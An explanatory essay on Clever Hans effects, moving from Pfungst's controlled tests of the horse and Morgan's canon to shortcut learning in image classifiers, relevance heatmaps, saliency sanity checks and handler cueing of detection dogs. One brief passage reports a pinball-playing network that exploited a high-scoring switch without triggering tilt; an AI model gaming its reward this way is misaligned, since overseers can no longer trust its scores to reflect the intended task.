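# Clever Hans effects and shortcut explanations in machine learning

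## What does it mean to explain an impressive performance away?

A Clever Hans effect is a success that comes from a cue the tester did not notice. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, traced his answers to the questioners' tiny, unintentional movements. Machine-learning researchers now use the horse's name for systems that give right answers based on the wrong evidence. In both cases, people disagree about how much ability a correct answer shows.

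In an example from the Center for Inquiry (2013), someone asked Hans for three times four and he tapped twelve times. He may have multiplied, or he may have started tapping when the question ended and stopped when the questioner, who knew the answer, gave some sign that twelve was enough. The second method requires sharp senses but no arithmetic from Hans. A spectator sees twelve taps either way, and adding spectators doesn't help much. Carl Stumpf, the Berlin psychologist who led the inquiry, recalls in his introduction to Pfungst's book that thousands of spectators, including first-rate trick-trainers, watched for months and found no regular signal.

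In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, programs that label pictures, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image in numbers. Both scored very well on categories such as "car", "train" and "horse". The team then worked out which pixels each decision rested on. On some of the horse pictures, the network's decision rested on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's rested mostly on the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. The tags had gone unnoticed because people don't look through ten thousand photographs one by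 one.

A *deflationary explanation* accounts for a performance with less ability than the performance seems to show. Explaining a performance away means accepting such an explanation. Hans still tapped twelve times and the Fisher vector model still gave the correct label, but Hans is no longer credited with multiplying, or the model with recognising horses. In both cases, the deflationary explanation is that the answer came from a *cue*, a feature of the test situation that gives away the answer without the ability being tested. A Clever Hans predictor is a trained model whose correct outputs depend on a cue that its testers missed.

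An explanation that credits the performer with less ability may still leave something impressive. Hans was worse at arithmetic than his admirers thought, but he was better at reading people's movements than the experts had expected. Stumpf confesses that he had not believed a horse could perceive movements that a sharp-eyed circus manager missed.

We give deflationary explanations of people's performances too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student is cheating, or has memorised the answers to questions the tutor reuses, in which case the cue is the question itself.

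In the same paper, "deflationism" means the much broader view that every attribution of a mind to a language model is a mistake. Here, a deflationary explanation concerns only a particular performance and a particular ability, so one can accept it for one system and reject it for another. Lapuschkin and colleagues had good reason to accept it for one of their two classifiers and reject it for the other, even though both were classifying the same horse pictures.

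More of the same evidence can't show which explanation is right. If Hans gets the next hundred sums right in front of the same knowing questioners, both explanations predicted that. Telling them apart takes a *control*, a changed test condition in which the cue explanation and the ability explanation predict different results. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, Hans should still succeed if he calculates but fail if he reads the questioner. Similarly, if the tag is cut out of the photograph, the decision of a model that recognises horses should hardly change. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model's decision for "horse" weakened significantly and the network's barely changed.

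### Morgan's canon

People often form opinions before anyone has run the control. Students of animal behaviour had a rule for that situation ten years before Hans became famous. In 1894 the British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out what his readers soon called Morgan's canon in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. He wrote that we may never interpret an action as the outcome of a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one can account for it.

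Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, an entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, reproduces Morgan's picture of his dog lifting the latch of a gate with its head. A passer-by might well think the dog understood how latches work. On Morgan's account, the dog lifted the latch by accident, got out, and came to repeat what had worked. Under the canon, the passer-by should prefer Morgan's explanation, because learning from a lucky accident is lower on his scale than understanding a mechanism.

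Morgan aimed his canon against human-like explanations of animal behavior, which he thought tempted people by their simplicity. He did not present it as an appeal to *parsimony*, the preference for the explanation that assumes less, other things being equal. He grants that reason may in many cases seem the simplest explanation of what a clever animal does, but replies that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. A sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation for the canyon of the Colorado than slow erosion by a stream, yet geologists accept erosion. Later writers often attributed nearly the opposite view to Morgan, which is part of why Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls the canon perhaps the most misrepresented statement in the history of the field.

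Morgan based his canon on evolution rather than simplicity. He argued that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so a given animal may not have evolved the higher ones, and a scientist should not assume them without good reason. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace the argument to two assumptions: an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Both assumptions are about evolved organisms, so applying the canon to software requires a different argument. Morgan also says in the 1903 edition that the canon does not rule out the higher interpretation of an action when there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

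Halina distinguishes two main ways of reading the canon today. The dominant one treats it as a parsimony rule, but it is hard to decide what to count. One could prefer the hypothesis that gives the animal the fewest cognitive processes, or the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes along the family tree. Or one could rank processes, with associative learning (linking things that regularly occur together) at the bottom and things like imagination near the top. These approaches conflict in practice. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, so a rule that minimises evolutionary changes may favour giving them human-like causal learning on top of associative learning, which means more cognitive processes.

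The case of Hans has the same difficulty. In the summer of 1904, a neutral judge looking for the hypothesis that assumed less might not have picked the right one. One hypothesis was that a horse had learned some arithmetic after long and systematic instruction. The other, which turned out to be right, was that the owner and a string of strangers were all unknowingly giving the horse the same kind of signal, and that the horse could see it when professional trainers could not.

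The other reading treats the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, the attribution of human psychological traits to things that may not have them. On this reading, human observers tend to see animals as too human-like, and the canon corrects for this by requiring them to show that basic mechanisms cannot account for a behaviour before they credit the animal with anything more. This reading depends on evidence that observers have this bias, not on a theory of simplicity. It gives no help if they have the opposite bias, a worry that Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, raises about people who measure animals against an inflated picture of human performance. Halina, drawing on Thomas, also raises a problem for it as a reading of Morgan himself. Morgan told psychologists to study their own minds first and then reason by analogy to the animal's, which is a partly anthropomorphic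 method.

### Training data, test data and spurious correlations

A neural network is a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. To make an image classifier, engineers show the network labelled examples (this picture is a horse, this one is a car), called the *training data*. They measure how far the network's outputs are from the labels, change the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this many thousands of times. No one writes down a rule for what a horse looks like, so engineers can build a classifier that works without knowing what it bases its answers on.

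To check the result, researchers use *test data*, examples that the network did not see in training. They usually split one large collection at random, so the test data come from the same source as the training data. This exposes a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a cue found throughout the collection, because the cue appears in both the training and test data.

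Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. At least three rules would have produced that score: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No test drawn from the same source can tell these rules apart, so Geirhos and colleagues also used pictures that differed systematically from the training data, with the stars and moons in other positions. The network fell to random guessing because it had been going by position.

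Position in that example, like the source tag on the horse photographs, has a *spurious correlation* with the label. The feature and the label occur together in the collected data, but the feature is not part of what the label means, and the correlation may vanish in other data. Lapuschkin and colleagues equate reliance on such correlations with what psychologists call the Clever Hans phenomenon. They warn that a model that relies on one will probably fail when people use it where the correlation doesn't hold. *Shortcut* is the more common word in machine learning for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this research, notes that people seldom define Clever Hans behaviour formally and treats it as the same thing as a shortcut.

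A *language model* is a neural network fitted to a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The same reasoning about cues and controls applies, but the temptation to read ability into the output is stronger than with a tapping hoof. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Descartes held that using words appropriately in context was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that Turing built his test around conversation. Until recently, nearly all long, fitting, original prose came from people. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that people see these systems as more human-like than they are, especially as the systems get better at mimicking human language. Using words like "knows" and "believes" for them strengthens this tendency.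 This is a reason to be suspicious of first impressions, but it doesn't settle any particular case, and the 2026 overview states that some psychological descriptions of an artificial system may be correct.

### Hypothesis or default

Geirhos and colleagues propose a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which we should never attribute something to a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain it. Someone who follows that advice might be doing either of two quite different things.

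Someone who explains an impressive performance away might be putting forward a hypothesis. They name a cue, predict how the score should change when the cue is removed, and run the control. The deflationary explanation could turn out to be wrong, as it would have for the Fisher vector model if cutting out the tag had changed nothing. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, thinks Morgan wanted something close to this. Curry reads Morgan's canon as requiring only that researchers consider the other fair interpretations before accepting the first that comes to mind, and thinks the behaviourists who later took it for a ban on animal minds misread it.

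Or they might be holding a *standing default*, a deflationary explanation they presume true whether or not anyone has tested it in the case at hand. According to the historian Gregory Radick (2000), the canon's legacy is that objective observers of animals since Morgan have presumed reason absent until someone shows otherwise. Grzankowski and colleagues argue for a default in the opposite direction. They hold that when something converses coherently and knowledgeably, it is reasonable to start by assuming it has a mind of some sort, until there is a special reason to think the appearances mislead.

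A Berliner who had never seen Hans might have said in August 1904 that horses can't do sums, so the questioners must be tipping him off. Stumpf, by his own account, would not publicly support any view before a thorough investigation, and he was ready to grant the horse conceptual thinking if nothing else explained the facts. By December he had reached the same conclusion as the Berliner. Stumpf could justify it with his controls, but the Berliner had none, so if he was entitled to his confidence, something else must have justified it. What could that be, and would it still hold when the performer is a machine?

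## Why did Pfungst's controls settle the question when suspicion had not?

The Berliner who guessed at a tip-off in August 1904 was one of many people with a theory. Pfungst, who carried out the experiments for Stumpf's inquiry, collected the explanations in circulation, which included the questioner's tone of voice, smell and body heat, an electrical stimulus travelling underground to the hoof, and "N-rays", a short-lived scientific fashion, supposedly coming from the brain. Others blamed hypnotic suggestion or fraud. After Stumpf published his report in December, several people announced with satisfaction that he had finally "confessed" to their own view. Stumpf replied that mere affirmations had no value when people had already proposed every kind of explanation. That seems right, because with so many guesses one was bound to be close to the truth, and the person who made it had no better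 grounds than the person who believed in N-rays.

### What a cue explanation has to show

Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward a little after asking a question and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans seemed to start tapping at the lean and stop at the jerk. Pfungst then listed what would have to be true if these movements guided the horse. Von Osten, the former mathematics teacher who owned and taught Hans, would make them every time Hans answered him correctly, and so would everyone else who got right answers. The movements would be missing or badly timed when the answers were wrong. A questioner who held them back would get wrong answers, and one who made them deliberately would get whatever answer he chose.

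To show that a cue explains the answers, an experimenter must find the cue present when the answer is right, make the answers fail by removing it, and produce any chosen answer by supplying it, because each result alone is weak evidence.

Even if the questioner jerked his head at every right answer, he might have done so because he saw the horse finish. To check, Pfungst and his colleagues timed both movements. One observer stopped a watch at the head jerk, and another stopped a second watch when Hans drew back his foot. For Pfungst and for Schillings, a zoologist who had become the horse's champion, the jerk usually came first. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the results were poor, and in all of Stumpf's first eight timings the horse moved first. Pfungst blamed lack of practice. The later series supported him, but von Osten declined to take part in another, and a hostile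 reader could have said that the observers had practised until they saw what they expected.

A *removal test* removes the cue without changing the task. Pfungst ran two such tests. In one, he showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, so nobody could jerk his head at the right moment. In the other, he fitted Hans with blinders that hid the questioner. Hans failed both tests.

Tests that remove a cue can mislead in either direction. If some of the cue leaks through, the performer passes and seems to have the ability. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in over a third of the trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had seen nothing, so the horse seemed not to need visual signs.

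The opposite danger is that a control ruins the performance by upsetting the performer. Checking for this is a fourth requirement, which Pfungst didn't list but did meet in his experiments. While Hans still wore the larger blinders, the questioner stepped forward into his view and set the same problem again. Hans was right 89% of the time, against 6% when he couldn't see the questioner, so he wasn't failing because the blinders bothered him.

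That check doesn't rule out the possibility that Hans was too distressed to count. When he couldn't see his questioner, he strained to find him, and he raved and tore at the lines if anyone tried to tie him. It's plausible that distress affected his performance. *You Are Not My Handler!*, a study of nine detection dogs that each worked with two handlers, found that the dogs were more distracted and missed more targets with the second handler. Three didn't work for that handler at all, but that doesn't mean they couldn't smell. In the card tests, though, the questioner stood in his usual place, in full view, and Hans still failed, so distress at not seeing him can't explain those failures.

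In a *steering test*, an experimenter supplies or alters the cue to see whether the answer follows it. Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. When Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping, though nobody had asked a question.

The questioner's cues also explained details that admirers had attributed to the horse's mind. Hans sometimes drew back his foot halfway through a tap, as if he had caught himself about to make a mistake. Pfungst found that this happened when the signal to stop came slightly late. Hans also tapped faster when the answer was a large number, which many people took as a sign of intelligence. Pfungst found that Hans sped up whenever the questioner bent further forward, as von Osten did when he expected a long count.

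Steering Hans with deliberate signals would not have settled the question on its own either. Circus horses follow a trainer's deliberate signals, and a horse that could do sums might learn to follow them too. The removal tests showed that Hans needed something from the questioner. Pfungst also made his signals more like natural ones by concentrating on a number and paying no attention to his own movements. When asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans answered 6, then 2, then 27, depending on which number Pfungst had in mind.

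### How much did the failures weigh?

A likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how strongly a card test result supports one explanation over the other. It is the probability of the result if Hans depends on a cue, divided by the probability of the same result if he can read. A ratio of 1 means that the result supports neither explanation over the other.

When the questioner knew the number on the card, Hans got 41 of 42 right. That score is about equally likely whether Hans was reading the card or watching the questioner for cues (a likelihood ratio of about 1), which is why months of public showings had not settled the question.

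When nobody knew the number, Hans got about 4 of 49 right. Suppose that a reading horse would still succeed 98% of the time, and that a horse with no cue would guess right 10% of the time, the upper limit of what Pfungst found in such tests. Each wrong answer then favours the cue explanation by 0.90 / 0.02, or 45 to 1. Each right answer favours reading by 0.98 / 0.10, or about 10 to 1. For all 49 trials together:

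(0.10⁴ × 0.90⁴⁵) / (0.98⁴ × 0.02⁴⁵) ≈ 10⁷⁰

The exact exponent is unreliable because the calculation assumes independent trials, and these all involved one horse in one courtyard. If only one trial in ten provided new information, the ratio would fall to about 10⁷, which is still strong evidence.

The more serious limitation is that the calculation compares only a horse who reads with one who guesses. It leaves out a horse who can read but is put off by the procedure. If he were put off so badly that he did no better than guessing, 4 right out of 49 would be just as likely as under the cue explanation, and more trials of the same kind would never help distinguish the two. Von Osten offered a version of this explanation in September, when he warned investigators that Hans would be aware that his master didn't know the number and might be in the mood to play a prank.

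Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't, which rules out some of these rival explanations. Hans tapped 14 when shown an 8 that nobody else could see, but tapped 8 when the questioner had seen the number too. Tiredness or a bad mood can't explain this, since neither would come and go on every other trial. But alternation doesn't rule out a prankster horse that misbehaves exactly when the questioner doesn't know the answer.

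The steering tests rule out a prank or distress as the explanation for Hans's wrong answers. The questioner knew the right answer and stood in his usual place, so Hans had no reason to play a prank. Asked for 3 plus 4, a horse who could add should have tapped 7. If something had upset him, his mistakes should have been scattered, but they landed on the number Pfungst had secretly chosen. If an upset horse picked evenly among the numbers from 1 to 20, the chance of matching the questioner's choice 26 times in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁴. Even if Hans could add but ignored the sum whenever he had a head movement to follow, adding would have played no part in any answer he gave to a questioner he could see.

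### What the September commission had excluded

Thirteen men, including Stumpf, had carefully examined Hans on 11 and 12 September 1904 and found no tricks. Some watched von Osten's head, others his eyes or one of his hands, while Paul Busch, a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched his whole body. Their report ruled out intentional signals and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar".

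Stumpf explained afterwards that Busch would have spotted any of the usual training signals, whether or not von Osten meant to give them. That was a fair reason to rule out the usual signals, but not a signal that nobody had met before. Stumpf told a newspaper reporter that the commission might have had such unfamiliar signals in mind, and the reporter's article presented them as the most probable explanation. Much of the public, however, took the commission's report to mean that there were no signals and that Hans could therefore think.

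The commission did try some stronger tests. In one, von Osten bent down behind another questioner, back to back, so that Hans couldn't see him, and Hans made very few errors. This helped clear von Osten, which was the commission's main purpose. But the new questioners were asking simple arithmetic, so they knew the answers and supplied the cue in his place.

In another test, Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the answer. Pfungst suspected that some of those present still had the number in mind and that Hans was responding to one of them, though he couldn't confirm it. Pfungst had seen something similar in his own tests, when Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right and the keeper, who was standing by, knew the answers to those four.

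Observers watching for signals can rule out only the ones they think to look for. If nobody present knows the answer, nobody can give it away, even in a way no one has imagined. Stumpf had expected a faint nasal whisper, and the test worked even though he was wrong. Hans could also have passed the test, and Pfungst wrote that success would have ended the examination and justified everything von Osten claimed.

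Keeping people ignorant of the answer removes only the cues that pass through people. *Working Dogs*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes medical detection dogs whose performance at sniffing urine samples suddenly dropped. Guest and colleagues found that the dogs had relied partly, in training, on whether someone had put a urinalysis dipstick in the sample. That cue would have remained even if the handler had known nothing about the samples.

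Pfungst relied on inference in one case. Grabow, a former school-board member who had signed the September report, published a large number of successes in tests where the questioner supposedly didn't know the answer. Pfungst couldn't analyse them because Grabow hadn't described the conditions properly, but he wrote that he had no doubt missing precautions explained them. He had some reason for confidence, since missing precautions had already produced successes in his own tests, but nobody had tested that explanation on Grabow's trials.

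### What was left of Hans

Pfungst concluded that Hans could see movements far smaller than an average person can. He estimated von Osten's head jerk at no more than a fifth of a millimetre, and Hans responded accurately to such signals from as far as three and a half metres away. Pfungst also thought Hans had intense, sustained attention and a limited memory that linked the questioner's movements to a few of the horse's own habitual movements.

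Hans hadn't supplied the proof of animal thought that many people hoped for, but Pfungst didn't think a horse kept alone in a dark stall could represent animals in their natural state. He also rejected a return to Descartes's theory that animals are machines. He wouldn't rule out traces of conceptual thought in the animals closest to humans, and he added that nobody had yet suggested a suitable method for finding such thought.

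Stumpf went further in his December report. He argued that four years of patient, skilled teaching by von Osten had not brought out the slightest trace of conceptual thinking, and that this supported the old philosophical view that animals are incapable of it, at least up to and including hoofed animals. Pfungst's account of the lessons gives a reason to doubt this. Hans got a carrot for stopping at the right number, which he could do by watching for von Osten's head jerk. That cue was always there, while the wooden pins that von Osten set out for counting and the numbers he spoke changed from lesson to lesson and meant nothing to Hans. Since Hans never needed to count, his failure to learn is weak evidence about whether a horse could.

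### Did Hans teach his questioners?

The Belgian philosopher Vinciane Despret thinks this account is incomplete. In *The Body We Care For* (2004), she accepts that Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but suggests that he taught his questioners, without their knowledge, the gestures he needed from them.

Despret's best evidence is the sign for zero. When Pfungst had people think of "zero" in the laboratory, without the horse, they moved their heads in a tiny oval. With Hans, they made a tiny side-to-side shake, the movement Hans himself used for zero. Despret asks how people could have swapped their own gesture for the horse's unless he had taught it to them.

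Pfungst had noticed the same thing and tested whether such a swap could happen. He asked a man to think of "left" or "right", and responded to each thought with an arm movement, up for left and down for right. At first the man's eyes moved left and right with his thoughts. After the seventh trial they almost always moved up and down, and he had no idea he was doing it. Similar tests worked on other people, who considered the arm movements a pointless whim.

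Despret is right that the influence ran both ways, and Pfungst's experiments support her. But they also suggest that little feedback is needed. The man in the laboratory saw only an arm going up or down after each thought, and that was enough to change his gestures. A horse that regularly shakes his head at the right moment could have the same effect without intending to teach anyone.

Hans didn't have to teach his questioners the most important cue either, a slight jerk of the head. Pfungst took the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people, some of them children of five and six, thought of numbers. All but two jerked their heads slightly when he reached their number. Most people seem to do this when they stop waiting.

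Despret also points out that some questioners got better with practice, and takes this as a sign that Hans was training them. Pfungst's success rate for the number 7 rose from 53% in the first half of his trials to 96% in the second, while von Osten, who had years of practice, stayed at around 90%. The horse's hits and misses may well have shaped what Pfungst did. But Despret goes beyond the evidence when she describes Hans as wanting to help his questioners succeed. A horse who wanted carrots would have behaved the same way, and she doesn't offer a test to distinguish the two motives.

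Despret has a stronger point about how later psychologists used the story. In an experiment she retells, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave students ordinary rats that he had labelled "bright" or "dull" at random, and the "bright" ones did better in a maze. Rosenthal suggested that students handled the supposedly bright rats more gently. If so, the students' expectations may have improved the rats' actual learning, which is different from a questioner giving away an answer. In the abstract of a later piece, Despret (2015) complains that the accusation of a "Clever Hans effect" is often overstated and needs careful differentiation, and Rosenthal's experiment looks like a case that needs it.

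### Handlers and detection dogs

The same care is necessary with police dogs. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams of a handler and a dog trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team carried out two sets of four short searches, 144 searches in all. No drugs or explosives were present, so any alert was false. In one search of each set, the researchers falsely told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In another, they hid sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs. They did both in one of the remaining searches and neither in the other.

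This is close to a steering test, except that the researchers steered the handler's belief rather than the cue itself. In a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the researchers report that the total number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but their locations did. Handlers reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls. In *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*, Intagliata wrote that the study showed dogs called more false alarms when their handlers believed there was something to find, which is true of the marked spots but not of the total.

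The researchers speculated that the dogs were responding to subtle visual cues from their handlers, according to *Drug Dogs More Likely To ‘False Report’ When Their Handlers Believe Contraband* (2011), a notice from NORML, a group that campaigns for legal cannabis. That would make the dogs a lot like Hans. But the handlers reported the alerts, and *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* separates two mistakes handlers can make, calling an alert the dog hasn't given and unintentionally cueing the dog to give one. The handlers quoted in *Insights from the field* acknowledge that a dog's response may be subtle or ambiguous and require a judgement call. Either mistake would produce alerts next to the paper, but if the handlers were only misreading their dogs, the dogs weren't following a cue.

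A dog-sport blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes another study with a contrary result, in which dogs indicated target scents independently of what their handlers believed. False alerts rose with the handlers' beliefs, but the increase was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that beliefs had no effect. The two studies may not conflict, because a dog can follow a real scent whatever its handler thinks, and the handler's belief may matter most when there is no scent to find.

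UC Davis Health (2011), reporting on its own researchers' work, said that the factors behind the effect needed further study. Pfungst's methods suggest how to study them. Judges who don't know where the paper is could score the dogs from film with the handler cropped out, which would show whether the dogs were really alerting at the paper. If they were, researchers could then hide the handler from the dog.

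## How are neural networks caught using the wrong evidence?

Pfungst couldn't look inside Hans, so he found the head jerk by watching the people around the horse. A trained model is easier to inspect because a researcher can read every number in it and trace an answer back to the part of the picture it came from. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the two horse classifiers, and their paper established the term "Clever Hans predictor".

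The test scores did not look suspicious. Average precision on "horse", which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above those without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the neural network. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, had already traced the Fisher vector model's decisions to the source tag. By then researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years.

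In a removal test, cutting out the tag stopped the Fisher vector model from recognising the horse in some pictures. In a steering test, Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the model had correctly labelled "car", and the label changed to "horse". Their supplement shows a sports car on a green meadow, with and without the tag. Horses often stand on grass, but the model found no horse in the version without the tag, so the grass alone didn't cause the "horse" label.

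Bob Sturm had earlier used Clever Hans's name in testing music classifiers. According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, he called any system a "horse" if it only seems to solve the problem it was given. The Fisher vector model doesn't quite fit this definition. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so a model that used only the tag would have scored far below 80%, and this one must have had some other way of getting the rest right.

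### Passing the score back to the pixels

The group's method, layer-wise relevance propagation, shares out a model's score among the pixels of the picture. A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, until the last layer gives a score for "horse". The method then goes through the layers in reverse. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

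R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, R_j is the share of the score that unit j has already received, and R_i is the share that unit i gets.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and the final unit got 6 of that from unit A and 4 from unit B. If two-thirds of A's input came from pixels in the lower left corner and the rest from the horse's back, the corner gets 4 of A's 6 and the back gets 2. If B's input came equally from both places, each gets 2 of B's 4. The corner ends up with 6 and the back with 4, which add up to the original 10. Colouring each pixel by its share produces a *heatmap*.

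A negative share means that part of the picture counted against the label. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mostly by the water at the bottom of the picture. In several photographs, boats that hid some of the water got negative shares, so the model was counting the boats themselves as evidence against "boat". When the researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane". In the neural network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat".

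A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relied on, but a person has to work out which feature of that part mattered. That can be hard even when the heatmap highlights the right object. A heatmap centred on a sheep, for example, doesn't show whether the model would mistake a woollen blanket for a sheep. Both models based their decisions about sheep on the animal itself, but Bach and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector model was using the texture of the wool while the network was using the animal's outline.

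### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Studying heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups similar ones. They made a heatmap for every picture in a category and shrank each one to a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They then linked each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and looked for clusters with many links within them and few to other heatmaps.

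The researchers estimated the number of clusters by turning the links between heatmaps into a matrix called a graph Laplacian and calculating its eigenvalues, which summarise its structure. If the heatmaps formed four clusters with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so they looked for a run of values close to zero followed by a sudden jump. A person then examined examples from each cluster.

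The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. The model relied on a horse and rider in the first group, on wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events in the second, and on the source tag in the last two, one made up of upright pictures and the other of wide ones. This explains how the model scored so well when so few pictures had tags. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, where a hurdle is nearly as good a sign of a horse as the tag.

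The computer can find the groups, but it can't determine which of them are legitimate. Lapuschkin and colleagues treat "horse and rider" as a sound basis for the label. But *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), which presents new heatmaps for two of these horse pictures, describes both the rider in one and the watermark in the other as Clever Hans effects. Whether a rider is valid evidence depends on what the model is for, since a model that has to find horses in a field can't rely on a rider any more than on a hurdle.

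The neural network also turned out to use a cue of its own. In 2015 Bach and colleagues had concluded that it based its decisions on the objects and ignored their surroundings. They had measured this by comparing the average relevance of pixels outside a box around the object with that of pixels inside. "Aeroplane" was one of the categories where the network seemed to use the surroundings least.

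Spectral relevance analysis found that the network had several strategies for recognising "aeroplane", one of which used the edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have plain blue sky at the border, so the padding became a strip of uniform blue. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed a lot, which confirmed that the padding mattered.

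So the network that had seemed sound compared with the Fisher vector model was also a Clever Hans predictor, at least for some aeroplanes. The earlier inspection had the same weakness as the September commission's examination of Hans.

Heatmaps also exposed odd behaviour in a network trained to play a pinball video game. Its decisions didn't depend on the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without setting off the tilt penalty. Lapuschkin and colleagues put this alongside the horse tag as something people might call cheating. The cases differ in an important way, though, because the tag gave away the right answer to a question about horses, while the pinball network was asked for a high score and got one.

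### Can a heatmap be wrong?

Bach and colleagues tested their heatmaps by replacing regions of a picture with random noise, starting with the region the heatmap ranked highest, and measuring how quickly the model's score fell. If the heatmap identifies the regions the model relies on, the score should fall faster than when they replace regions in random order, and it did. The comparison with random order matters because noise makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, which might lower the score whichever regions it covers.

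The same test was used to choose between versions of the method. The version that did best for the Fisher vector model included a stabilising constant, so the pixels' shares no longer added up exactly to the model's score. A heatmap's accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend on the shares adding up exactly.

Other kinds of heatmap have done badly in tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared several popular methods with an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. The results looked alike, even though the edge detector had no connection to the classifier or its training data. The paper proposed two checks. The first compares a trained network's heatmaps with those of the same network after its weights are replaced by random numbers. The second compares them with the heatmaps of a network trained on shuffled labels, which leave nothing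 meaningful to learn. A heatmap that explains a network's decisions should look very different after either change.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), heatmaps from two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, didn't depend on the network's learned parameters or its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed tests for this dependence. It also shows heatmaps of a handwritten zero that, for most methods, look much the same whether the network was trained on real labels or random ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes one of the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, so passing it doesn't show that a method's heatmaps are right.

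*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome depends on the pictures used. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check, giving clearly different heatmaps for a random network. Perhaps almost any outline of a single large object looks like a sensible explanation. The paper notes that the "correct" heatmap is generally unknown. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its heatmaps changed a great deal when the model's parameters were randomised.

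The dispute matters little for the horse tag, because cutting the tag out and pasting it onto a car would have been just as informative if someone had noticed the tag by luck. It matters much more when someone offers a clean heatmap as evidence that a model uses no hidden cue, because there may be no experiment to check that claim.

### Silence in clinical recordings

Researchers have trained many programs to detect illness from a person's voice. Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cite this result and look for similar effects in five other collections.

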